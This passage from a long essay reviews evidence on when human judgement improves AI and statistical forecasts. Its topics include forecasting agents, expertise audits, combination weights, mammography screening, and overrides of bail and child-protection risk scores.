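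The count of 24 errors may be too low, because the reviewers didn't read the agent's other 1,287 forecasts, some of which may have been right for bad reasons. Newer systems may make fewer errors, and Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's latest model. Liptay and colleagues could not fairly test its successor, Opus 4.7, because the newer model's training data ran to January 2026 and seemed to include some of the answers.

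### Research in place of experience

De Neufville grants that language models lack people's tacit sense of how things tend to go, which comes from living, but he thinks research can often replace it. He gives the example of a question about the Pope's travel, for which Preseen's system monitored Vatican newsletters. A Vatican correspondent might have sensed the answer from experience, but the newsletters may be a perfectly good substitute.

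The FutureSearch results partly support him. When Liptay and colleagues replaced the Opus model's search tools with research summaries prepared in advance, its Brier score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153. That difference is about the same as the gap between the best and third-best agents in the main test. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well either way.

*Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) reports interviews with 15 people who had built prize-winning forecasting bots. One described a question about how many cities a website would list. His bot took an image of the page, counted 29 dots on a map, and found that the page had last changed in 2022. It then looked up the author on LinkedIn, found that he had changed jobs at about the time the updates stopped, and gave a 90% chance that the number would stay at 29. The builder said the bot did very well on the question.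 This is one anecdote from the bot's own builder, but if a colleague of the website's author had made the same forecast, most people would have called it inside knowledge.

The builders also described facts that their bots could not access. Some were in interactive dashboards, where a visitor has to click through several filters to see a result that no search engine indexes. Others, such as current plywood prices at the hardware chain Home Depot, were behind technical or legal barriers. De Neufville likewise complains of web pages that only people can read, not AI agents. A person can help a great deal here by copying a number from a screen, which takes no special insight.

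Extra context can make a forecast worse, however. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four older models on 150 questions with and without ten news snippets. The snippets raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions from 40% to 68%, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment questions from 68% to 40%. Each category had only 25 questions, so each change amounts to seven answers. One question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without the snippets, a model correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme, but it changed its answer when given news about the Mid-America Trucking Show. These models had no search tools. Current agents could look up what MATS stands for, but one sentence from someone who knew would also have prevented the mistake.

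Language models have also begun to do the demand planners' job. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, built an agent at the travel company Trip.com that starts from a statistical forecast, looks up holidays and similar past periods, and changes the figures for particular dates. It can't overwrite the original forecast, and it logs each change with the evidence for it. Fildes and Goodwin asked for such records in 2007, when none of the four companies they observed kept them effectively.

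The Trip.com team tested the agent on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route over the 2026 Spring Festival. During the holiday, the average error was 263% for the unadjusted forecast and 156% for a standard statistical method with holiday dates built in. The agent used sales around the festival in earlier years and cut the error to 33%. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) gives similar examples from stock-keeping, in which a language model detects a shift in demand or applies general knowledge about the seasons.

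One route and one festival are not much evidence, and Liao and colleagues did not compare the agent with a human planner, who would certainly have remembered Spring Festival. The case does show that software can now make the adjustments for public events that used to be a large part of the planner's contribution. But if a tour operator had phoned to cancel a block booking, the agent could not have adjusted for the cancellation unless someone had given it that information.

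### A test for human knowledge

Whether a particular person adds anything is a question with a statistical answer. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed a test that works even if the person is less accurate than the model. The idea is to hold the model's forecast fixed and see whether the person's judgement still helps to predict the outcome. In the manager's case it would go like this:

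1. For each past storm, write down the model's forecast, the manager's forecast and whether the district flooded.
2. Match the storms in pairs for which the model gave the same forecast, or nearly the same.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the manager's two forecasts.
4. Calculate her total squared error after the swaps. Repeat the shuffling a thousand times.
5. Count how often the shuffled forecasts do at least as well as her real ones. If that happens less than about 5% of the time, she was probably using something that the model's forecast left out.

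Suppose the model gave a 20% chance of flooding before each of two storms, while the manager gave 60% before the first and 10% before the second. The district flooded in the first storm and stayed dry in the second. Her squared errors total 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. With her forecasts swapped, they would total 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17. If she knew nothing the model didn't, the swapped order would have been just as likely as the real one. She could easily get one pair the right way round by luck, but not a long run of them.

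Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors decided whom to admit, and their decisions could be compared with a standard risk score based on nine measurements. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% later needed urgent treatment, died or came back within a month. By this standard, the doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have been right 66% of the time. It would have admitted 97% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors.

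Based on accuracy alone, the hospital might have used the score to decide admissions. The researchers then matched 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine measurements. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in only 2. Chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tries, so the doctors were using information that the score did not include. In the other 956 pairs, a swap would not have changed the number of errors, partly because the doctors had admitted nearly everybody.

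The test doesn't show what the doctors know that the score leaves out. It could be whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which a doctor can ask about. If that explains most of the result, the hospital could add a question about them to the form, and the doctors' advantage would shrink.

A positive result can also mislead when the person's judgement changes the outcome. If the manager evacuates the districts she is worried about, her prediction affects the number of deaths, though not the flood itself. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which applies a test of this kind to college advisers, warns that a link between advisers' actions and students' results may show only that the actions had an effect, good or bad. It recommends looking for separate evidence that advisers used facts missing from the risk score, such as a family emergency.

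A language model may also have had the fact but given it too little weight, as the Opus agent did with the climate summit on its second run. The manager would then pass the test without having any private information. She would still be useful, but the remedy would be to improve the model's reasoning.

The test can take years to produce enough cases. Ten storms a year make five pairs, and a pair is informative only if one storm causes a flood and the other doesn't. If one storm in five causes a flood, that happens in 32% of pairs, or 1.6 a year. A manager who was only guessing would get five informative pairs all right one time in 32, and even a manager who was never wrong would need about three years to produce that much evidence. A county could get an answer sooner by pooling several officers' forecasts, but the result would apply to the group rather than to her.

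Even if her judgement helps on average, it might add a lot when the floodgates are in use and nothing when they aren't. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) shows that it is possible to identify in advance the kinds of case in which human judgement improves on the algorithm, even where the algorithm is better overall.

### Telling the model

Meehl's formula had no input for the broken leg, so someone had to overrule it, and allowing that meant people could also overrule it for bad reasons. A language model accepts information in plain English. For most private information, the manager should therefore type it in and ask for a new forecast before deciding whether to change the 20% herself.

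She should say how she knows. "The harbour master saw at 4 p.m. that the north gate won't close" is much better than "there may be problems at the harbour", because models can give weak claims too much weight. In one of Karkar and Chopra's examples, a model's answer changed from a correct no to a wrong yes after it was given headlines saying that tariffs on China were likely to rise. She should also check that the forecast moves by a sensible amount. If it stays at 20%, either the gate doesn't matter much, perhaps because water reaches the district by another route, or the model has not accounted for what the gate does. Asking the model to explain its forecast will often show which.

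People who know that a pattern has broken can usually enter that into the model in the same way. The manager can write that the breakwater opened in March and that earlier storms are a poor guide to where the water will go. She doesn't have to work out the new probability herself, which people are often bad at. If the same sort of fact keeps coming up, the county should collect it routinely, as a hospital could do with information about blood thinners.

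This won't always work. A police officer may have a tip that the law forbids her to share with an outside company's software, or a fact may arrive too close to the deadline to rerun anything. In both cases a person has to make the adjustment. The planners' record suggests that people should adjust only for a large, specific reason and write it down, in a restricted file if necessary.

Tacit knowledge is the hardest case. The harbour master may be sure that the port authority won't fix the gate tonight but be unable to say why. Pressing him sometimes reveals that his instinct rests on a fact about the past that he can write down, such as that the authority has missed its last four deadlines. Even if it doesn't, he can still estimate a probability. He should record his estimate every time, before he sees the model's, so that the county can eventually run Alur and colleagues' test on him. Until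 it does, his confidence is weak evidence, since the clinicians who found too many exceptions were presumably confident too.

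## Combining a human forecast with a machine forecast

A person can improve an AI's forecast, even if the person is less accurate and has no private information, when the two tend to make different mistakes. A county with flood forecasts from both an emergency manager and an AI may therefore do better to combine them than to use only the one from the forecaster with the better record.

Suppose the best probability anyone could give with the available information is 30%. An AI forecasts 22% and a manager forecasts 40%. Her error is larger but in the opposite direction, so the average, 31%, is closer to 30% than either forecast. If she had forecast 20%, the average would have been 21%, which is worse than the AI's forecast.

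### How errors cancel

The correlation between two forecasters' errors, written ρ, measures how far they make the same mistakes. It is 1 if their errors always rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one forecaster tends to be too high when the other is too low. Suppose that neither the manager nor the AI is consistently too high or too low, and that their errors have standard deviations of 10 and 8 percentage points. If the county gives the manager's forecast a weight of w and the AI's a weight of 1 − w, the average squared error is

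w² × 10² + (1 − w)² × 8² + 2w(1 − w) × ρ × 10 × 8.

For a plain average, w is 0.5 and the average squared error is 41 + 40ρ. For the AI alone it is 8² = 64, so the plain average is better only if ρ is below 0.575.

Other weights may do better. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, traces the formula for the best weight to Bates and Granger in 1969. For these two forecasters it is

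w = (8² − ρ × 10 × 8) / (10² + 8² − 2ρ × 10 × 8) = (64 − 80ρ) / (164 − 160ρ).

The best weight on the manager's forecast falls to zero when ρ reaches 0.8, the AI's standard deviation divided by hers. The table gives the standard deviation of the combined forecast's error, which is 8 for the AI alone.

| Correlation of errors | Plain average | 25% weight on the manager | Best weight on the manager | Error with the best weight |
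|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.40 | 6.50 | 39% | 6.25 |
| 0.3 | 7.28 | 7.16 | 34% | 7.09 |
| 0.5 | 7.81 | 7.57 | 29% | 7.56 |
| 0.7 | 8.31 | 7.95 | 15% | 7.92 |
| 0.8 | 8.54 | 8.14 | 0% | 8.00 |

The county won't know ρ and will have to estimate it from past errors. It can't observe the best available probability of a flood, but it can ask both forecasters to predict the highest water level at the harbour gauge and measure their errors in centimetres. Even then, if the correlation over thirty storms was 0.5, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.7. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that weights estimated from past errors can be so unreliable that equal weights are often closer to the best ones. But equal weights are risky when one forecaster is clearly better. In this example, a 25% weight on the manager beats the AI alone whenever ρ is below 0.725, and is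 nearly as accurate as the best weight when ρ is low.

A second AI could also make different mistakes from the first. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading language models make highly correlated forecasts. The best combinations included accurate models that differed from the others, and Grok 4 contributed disproportionately for this reason. A person has less to correct if an AI forecaster already combines several such models.

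### When a gain is guaranteed

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a person who can compare her own forecasts with an AI's but doesn't know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. They look for a way of using the AI that reduces her average squared error in every situation she considers possible.

She can guarantee a gain if the AI's forecasts follow the truth at least a little and its errors are not positively correlated with hers. If the errors are positively correlated, she needs

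γ < δ × n,

where γ is the largest covariance between their errors that she considers possible (covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations). The smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth is δ, and n is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise. The more their mistakes coincide, the better the AI must be, or the worse she must be, for a guaranteed gain.

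Byun and Wilder ask when adding an AI improves a person's forecasts. Conversely, a county with an accurate AI needs to know when adding a person improves the AI's forecasts. If we swap the roles in their model, n becomes the share of noise in the AI's forecasts. A better AI has less noise, so it is harder to guarantee that adding a person will help.

They then compared human forecasts with GPT-5's on 181 ForecastBench questions and found that the errors were positively correlated, at 0.963. Some positive correlation is almost inevitable when the outcome is yes or no. If both forecasters give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both are 80 points too low. The 0.963 includes this shared error from chance, so it isn't comparable with the 0.575 in the flood example, which excludes chance.

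The figure may also be wrong. Byun and Wilder report average squared errors of 0.514 for the people and 0.451 for GPT-5, although always answering 50% would give 0.25. When they told GPT-5 to give a deliberately unreasonable forecast, its error fell to 0.216. These results suggest a problem with the scoring, so I would trust only the direction of the correlation.

 

The results on 43 social-science experiments are easier to believe. People predicted the sizes of the effects with an average squared error of 0.0104, compared with 0.0285 for a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. The correlation between the people's errors and the model's was 0.216. If neither side was biased, the weighting formula implies that averaging the two forecasts equally would have raised the error from the people's 0.0104 to about 0.0116, while giving the model a 21% weight would have lowered it to about 0.0090.

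### Experiments with people and AI together

In practice, people usually look at the AI's answer and decide how far to follow it, rather than calculating a weight. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 measurements of how people and AI performed together in 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Complementarity, where the combination beats both, was therefore not the usual result.

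The benefit of combining the two depended largely on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks and found that the AI spotted fake hotel reviews correctly 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. The AI was also right 73% of the time when classifying pictures of birds, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

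A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, so these losses are evidence against letting people adjust a better AI's answers, but much weaker evidence about averaging. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because whichever of the person or the AI did better in an experiment may have been partly lucky.

Most of those systems predate modern language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 measurements from 420 papers. People and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 measurements that allowed a comparison with AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of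 the task, though the studies differed in other ways too. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, but the overall pattern matches that of their earlier analysis.

### Forecasting teams

Few of these experiments involved forecasting world events. In a pilot reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had three-person teams forecast the outcomes of questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. Only some teams could use a language model, and each person entered their own forecast. Ming then grouped the AI users by how they had worked. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

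| Forecasters | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Four AI models alone | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The average for all 42 AI users works out at roughly 13.5, a little better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone. The nine best did slightly worse than the market price. People who scored well on perspective-taking tended to forecast more accurately with AI (their scores had a correlation of −0.32 with their error), while scores on tests of general cognitive ability were almost unrelated to accuracy.

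That supports the idea that how a person works with an AI matters. It doesn't support the title's claim about benchmarks, because Ming doesn't compare the teams by the model they used. Nine people could also come from as few as three teams, and sorting people by working style afterwards can't show that the style caused the result. Still, the 31.7 should worry an official who uses an AI to confirm her first guess.

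Results from simple averaging are also mixed. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on predicting the success of new ventures, in which averaging the best human's ranking with the best model's was less accurate than using the model's alone. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a market in which people and automated traders bet on whether 30 scientific findings would replicate. Adding people generally matched or improved on the results of the automated traders alone, except in marketing and education. With five findings per field, those exceptions could easily be chance. The automated traders used 41 features of each study, while people could read the whole paper, so people had a good chance of noticing something the traders missed.

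### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a rule for yes-or-no decisions that brings in a second person only when the first disagrees with the machine:

1. A person and a machine each decide without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Suppose each person is right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m, and their mistakes are independent. The rule is right with probability

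hm + h²(1 − m) + hm(1 − h).

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are right, where the two people are right and the machine is wrong, and where the machine and the second person are right and the first person is wrong. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the rule is right 82.6% of the time, and a majority vote of three people is right 78.4% of the time. The rule needs 1.38 people per case on average, compared with 2.42 for a vote that stops once two people agree.

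With a machine that is right 90% of the time, however, the rule is right only 86.8% of the time. It overrides the machine only when both people disagree with it, so it helps only if the people are more likely than the machine to be right in those cases. If each person's accuracy, h, is 70%, the machine's accuracy must be below h² / (h² + (1 − h)²), or about 84.5%, for the rule to help. The limit is lower if the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

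Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing datasets, on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasting. It beat a three-person majority by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it did worse than the machine alone on all six datasets. The forecasters were members of the public recruited online, so superforecasters might add more. The language model was from 2024, and human forecasts might improve a current model's results less. A county might still choose the rule because at least one person approves every decision, but it would give up some accuracy.

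### Breast cancer screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) used AI to replace part of this work. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to the standard method or to screening with AI. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

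Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard method. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. With AI, slightly fewer cancers appeared between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). That difference could be due to chance, but the trial established that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse on this measure.

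The AI helped decide where a second human reading was most useful, which is different from giving a radiologist a second opinion on every image. The trial can't separate the benefit of this sorting from the benefit of the marks. It also had no group screened by AI alone, so it doesn't show how much the remaining radiologists contributed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes another trial that did include an AI-only group. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

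### Four rules for combining forecasts

Suppose the AI gives a 20% chance of flooding and the manager gives 40%. A plain average is 30%, and an average that puts 25% of the weight on her forecast is 25%. Averaging takes little effort, is easy to check afterwards, and limits the damage from a bad hunch. But it applies the same weights whatever the reason for the disagreement. If her forecast is 40% because she has just seen a jammed floodgate, averaging discards much of what she knows.

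In that case it is better to let the machine adjust, by telling it about the floodgate and asking for a new forecast. In one test on the social-science experiments, Byun and Wilder gave GPT-5-mini a summary of the human forecasts and told it to move in the opposite direction from the people's likely error, by double the amount. Its squared error fell from 0.0285 to 0.0230, still more than twice the people's 0.0104. The instruction to double the correction means this is not a fair test of a sensible request, but the result does suggest giving the model facts and reasons as well as a number.

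If nobody can explain the disagreement, the county could ask a second person. Berger and colleagues tested this only with yes-or-no answers, but for probabilities the county could ask another officer whenever the two forecasts differ by more than, say, 10 points, and use the middle of the three. The county would then use 25% if he says 25%, but the manager's 40% if he says 50%. He should make his forecast before seeing the other two, and he will add less if he relies on the same briefing as the manager.

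The most common rule is to show the manager the AI's 20% and let her change it. She can respond immediately to anything she learns, but the experiments give little reason to expect her changes to improve the forecast when the AI is the better forecaster. Seeing the 20% first also makes her forecast less independent, even if automation bias doesn't lead her to accept it outright. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a wider version of this problem, in which forecasts become somewhat less diverse because many people privately consult the same model. If the county wants her to have the final say, it should still collect her independent forecast and the AI's first, so it can check whether her final forecasts beat both the AI's and a simple average of the two.

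## What happened when officials could override risk scores

For years, courts and child-protection agencies have shown officials a machine's prediction and let them override its recommendation. The prediction is usually a risk score, which estimates how likely a person or case is to have a bad outcome. The statistical models that produce these scores are much simpler than current AI forecasters, and many just add up points for facts such as age and past arrests. But the officials are professionals deciding real cases, so their overrides are better evidence about human review than most laboratory experiments.

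### Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. A bail judge decides whether a newly arrested person waits at home or in jail until the case ends. The law there lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning missing a court date or getting arrested again in the meantime.

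The judge receives a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct. The algorithm recommends detaining anyone with the highest score for risk of a new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and releasing everyone else. The report also includes facts that the algorithm doesn't use, such as details of the charge and signs of mental illness. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually takes less than five minutes.

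The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. But they paid some attention to the algorithm, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detain.

A judge might override the algorithm because she accepts less risk than its designers, even if she agrees with its predictions. Angelova and colleagues controlled for this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the city had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

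### Estimating what detained people would have done

It is hard to tell whether judges' overrides improve on the risk scores, because misconduct can be observed only among people judges release. If a judge detains a man with a low score, nobody learns whether he would have come to court. Looking at released people with low scores doesn't solve the problem, because judges may have detained the riskier people with similar scores. Conditional forecasts are hard to score for the same reason, since nobody sees the outcome when the condition isn't met.

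The data don't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released, and the comparison between judges and the algorithm depends heavily on what is assumed about them. Angelova and colleagues calculated that none of the judges did worse than the algorithm if every detained defendant would have misbehaved, but that 98% of the judges did worse if no detained defendant would have.

They narrowed this range by using the court's rota. Which judge hears a case depends on who is on shift, so judges working at similar times see similar defendants. Some of those judges release nearly everyone, and their cases show how nearly everyone would behave. The method works like this:

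1. For each judge, plot the share of defendants she released against the share of those who then misbehaved.
2. Draw a line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Nobody is in jail at that point, so the line gives an estimate of how often all defendants would misbehave. The answer was 14.7%.
3. Repeat this for only the defendants whom the algorithm would release. The answer was 13.8%.
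4. Do the same for other cut-off scores, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate, and compare every judge with it.

The results depend on extending the lines correctly, but the lines don't have to extend very far because many judges have high release rates. In a more cautious analysis, Angelova and colleagues extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% in the main analysis.

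### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. That estimate is much less certain than the 90%, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all judges.

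The judges seem to have been poor at picking out the riskiest defendants to detain. Of the people they released, 15.9% misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Releasing everyone would still have led to more incidents in total, because more people would have been free to commit them.

The city's algorithm was a simple points system. The share of judges who did worse rose to 95% when they were compared with a more sophisticated machine-learning model that used the same inputs.

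The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a group who very probably did worse than the algorithm and a more skilled group who were more likely to beat it. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and made similar use of the facts it included, but they differed in how they used information it left out.

The less skilled judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people when an official had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they also lowered their release rate in unrelated cases by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the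 skilled judges' rate hardly changed.

Twenty-eight judges answered a survey about what they considered when setting cash bail. The skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford to pay, and less on race. In practice, they also set cash bail less often and were more likely to require supervision or treatment for addiction. Treatment might itself prevent misconduct, in which case some of their advantage came from choosing better conditions for release rather than from better predictions. That would still be a reason to value these judges, but an algorithm that only recommends release or detention could not have gained the same advantage.

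### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to support the opposite conclusion. The judge decided whether to release people on a signature, with no money to deposit, or impose cash bail. For a random half of eligible defendants, the judge saw a score from the Public Safety Assessment, based on age and criminal history, and the recommendation that came with it.

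Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. They counted two kinds of error: needless cash bail, imposed on someone who would not have been arrested again if released on a signature, and signature release followed by a new arrest.

Nobody can see which cash bail decisions were needless, but random assignment lets researchers measure a change in their number. Suppose the judge decides 1,000 cases without the score and 1,000 with it. Because the cases are assigned at random, each group has about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature release. If the judge gives a signature release to 500 of these people without the score and 520 with it, the score has prevented about 20 needless cash bails.

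Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 points but did not significantly change either kind of error. Even a rule for deciding when to show the recommendation, fitted to the trial's own data, would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the county had followed the score automatically. No case was decided that way, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. Suppose the score would have imposed cash bail on 200 people whom the judge released and who stayed out of trouble, and would have released 100 people on whom the judge imposed cash bail. Even if all 100 would have stayed out of trouble, the score would have made 100 more needless cash bail decisions than the judge. If some of them would not have, the difference would be larger.

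In the real data, the score alone clearly led to more needless cash bail than the judge did, with no significant difference in releases followed by a new arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the score was less accurate than the judge, but this depends on how much each error matters. Overall, the judge was clearly better only if a needless cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by an arrest. If the two errors count equally, the overall result is ambiguous, though the judge was clearly better for non-white defendants. The score was not clearly better at any weight they tried.

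Llama 3, an older language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the score's inputs. It had none of the other facts in the case, so this is weak evidence about what a current AI system could do with the whole file.

The analysis used interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers how the county's score performed over the whole trial.

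### Why both bail results can be right

Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead tested the Public Safety Assessment's actual recommendations, including the cut-off for cash bail. A score can rank people better than a judge does and still lead to more errors if its cut-off is too strict.

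Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would be arrested again if released. A judge detains 20 people, including 8 of those who would be arrested again. The 20 people with the highest risk scores include 10 of those who would be arrested again, so the score ranks people better than the judge does. But the score's official cut-off is lower, and following it would mean detaining 40 people, including 14 who would be arrested again.

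| Who is detained | Needless detentions | Released and arrested again | Total errors | Share of released people arrested again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 15% |
| The 20 with the highest scores | 10 | 10 | 20 | 12.5% |
| The 40 above the official cut-off | 26 | 6 | 32 | 10% |

A researcher who compared the first two rows would prefer the score, but one who compared the first and third would prefer the judge, unless missed arrests mattered much more than needless detentions. The remedy in this example is to move the cut-off rather than return to the judge's ranking.

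The two studies also involved different algorithms and judges. The mid-Atlantic city had built its algorithm for its own defendants and updated it several times, while Dane County used a tool designed by the foundation Arnold Ventures (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, county memo). The Dane County trial followed only one judge, who may have been unusually good. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did badly, but some beat the algorithm, and a study of just one of those would have given a very different impression of human discretion.

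The studies also addressed different questions about people. All 62 judges in the city saw the algorithm's recommendation, so Angelova and colleagues can't say whether it improved their decisions. It may have helped every judge even if most still did worse than the algorithm alone.

### Child-protection workers in Colorado

In child protection, two large trials found that showing people a score improved results. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) worked with a Colorado county where teams of about six social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, choosing roughly 30%. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months and randomized whether the team could see a score for each family.

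The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The workers knew that it was based mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and left out the allegation that the team was meeting to discuss. They could already look up nearly everything that went into the score, so it helped mainly by summarising a long file.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which are a better test than the agency's own decisions. Among 3,431 children they could follow for long enough, those whose families' scores were available had 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries, averaging 0.15 visits per child instead of 0.21. The data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The researchers chose this group after registering their plans, but their main finding on harm also held in the full sample.

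The workers achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They didn't carry out more investigations or investigate high-scoring children more often, so they weren't obviously following the score. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm later if the score had been available. The agency left those children alone, so the teams had most likely become better at recognising who was safe.

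Notes from the meetings suggest how the score helped. When teams could see it, they were somewhat more likely to mention other children in the household and who had custody, and they talked more about whether a problem was new or urgent. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers some of the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could focus more on the current allegation. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, which fits this explanation. But this evidence is weaker than the hospital results, because Grimon and Mills chose which words to count based on their theory, after two more open-ended searches of the notes had found no pattern.

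In the trial, workers who could not see the score were far more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. This gap largely disappeared when workers could see the score. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Mixed results elsewhere

Workers in nearby Douglas County were less influenced by a similar score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed 41 team meetings about 207 reports, some of them with the score available. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored the rest. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away as too reliant on the past or lacking context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed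 a decision. They describe the effects in the larger Douglas County trial as uneven and unexpectedly modest.

The workers' complaint about context was accurate, since the tool used administrative records, but it is also an easy excuse for dismissing any score a worker dislikes. The transcripts don't rule out the kind of benefit that Grimon and Mills describe, because a team that glances at a score of 4 and then spends ten minutes discussing the bruise a teacher reported may never say that the score made a difference.

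Any benefit would also be harder to see in Douglas County, where a family reported a second time could move from one group to the other because officials assigned scores to teams. In Grimon and Mills's trial, families stayed in the same group throughout.

The second successful trial covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports that supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual records arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

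The score in Northampton County seems to have helped by directing attention to high-scoring children, as most people would expect, whereas in Grimon and Mills's county it helped without doing so. Later reports of maltreatment measure harm less directly than hospital records, because they miss maltreatment that nobody reports. They also leave out any harm a foster placement does to the child. Even so, two trials with several thousand cases each are good evidence that a score can help people protect children.

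### Would the score have done better alone?

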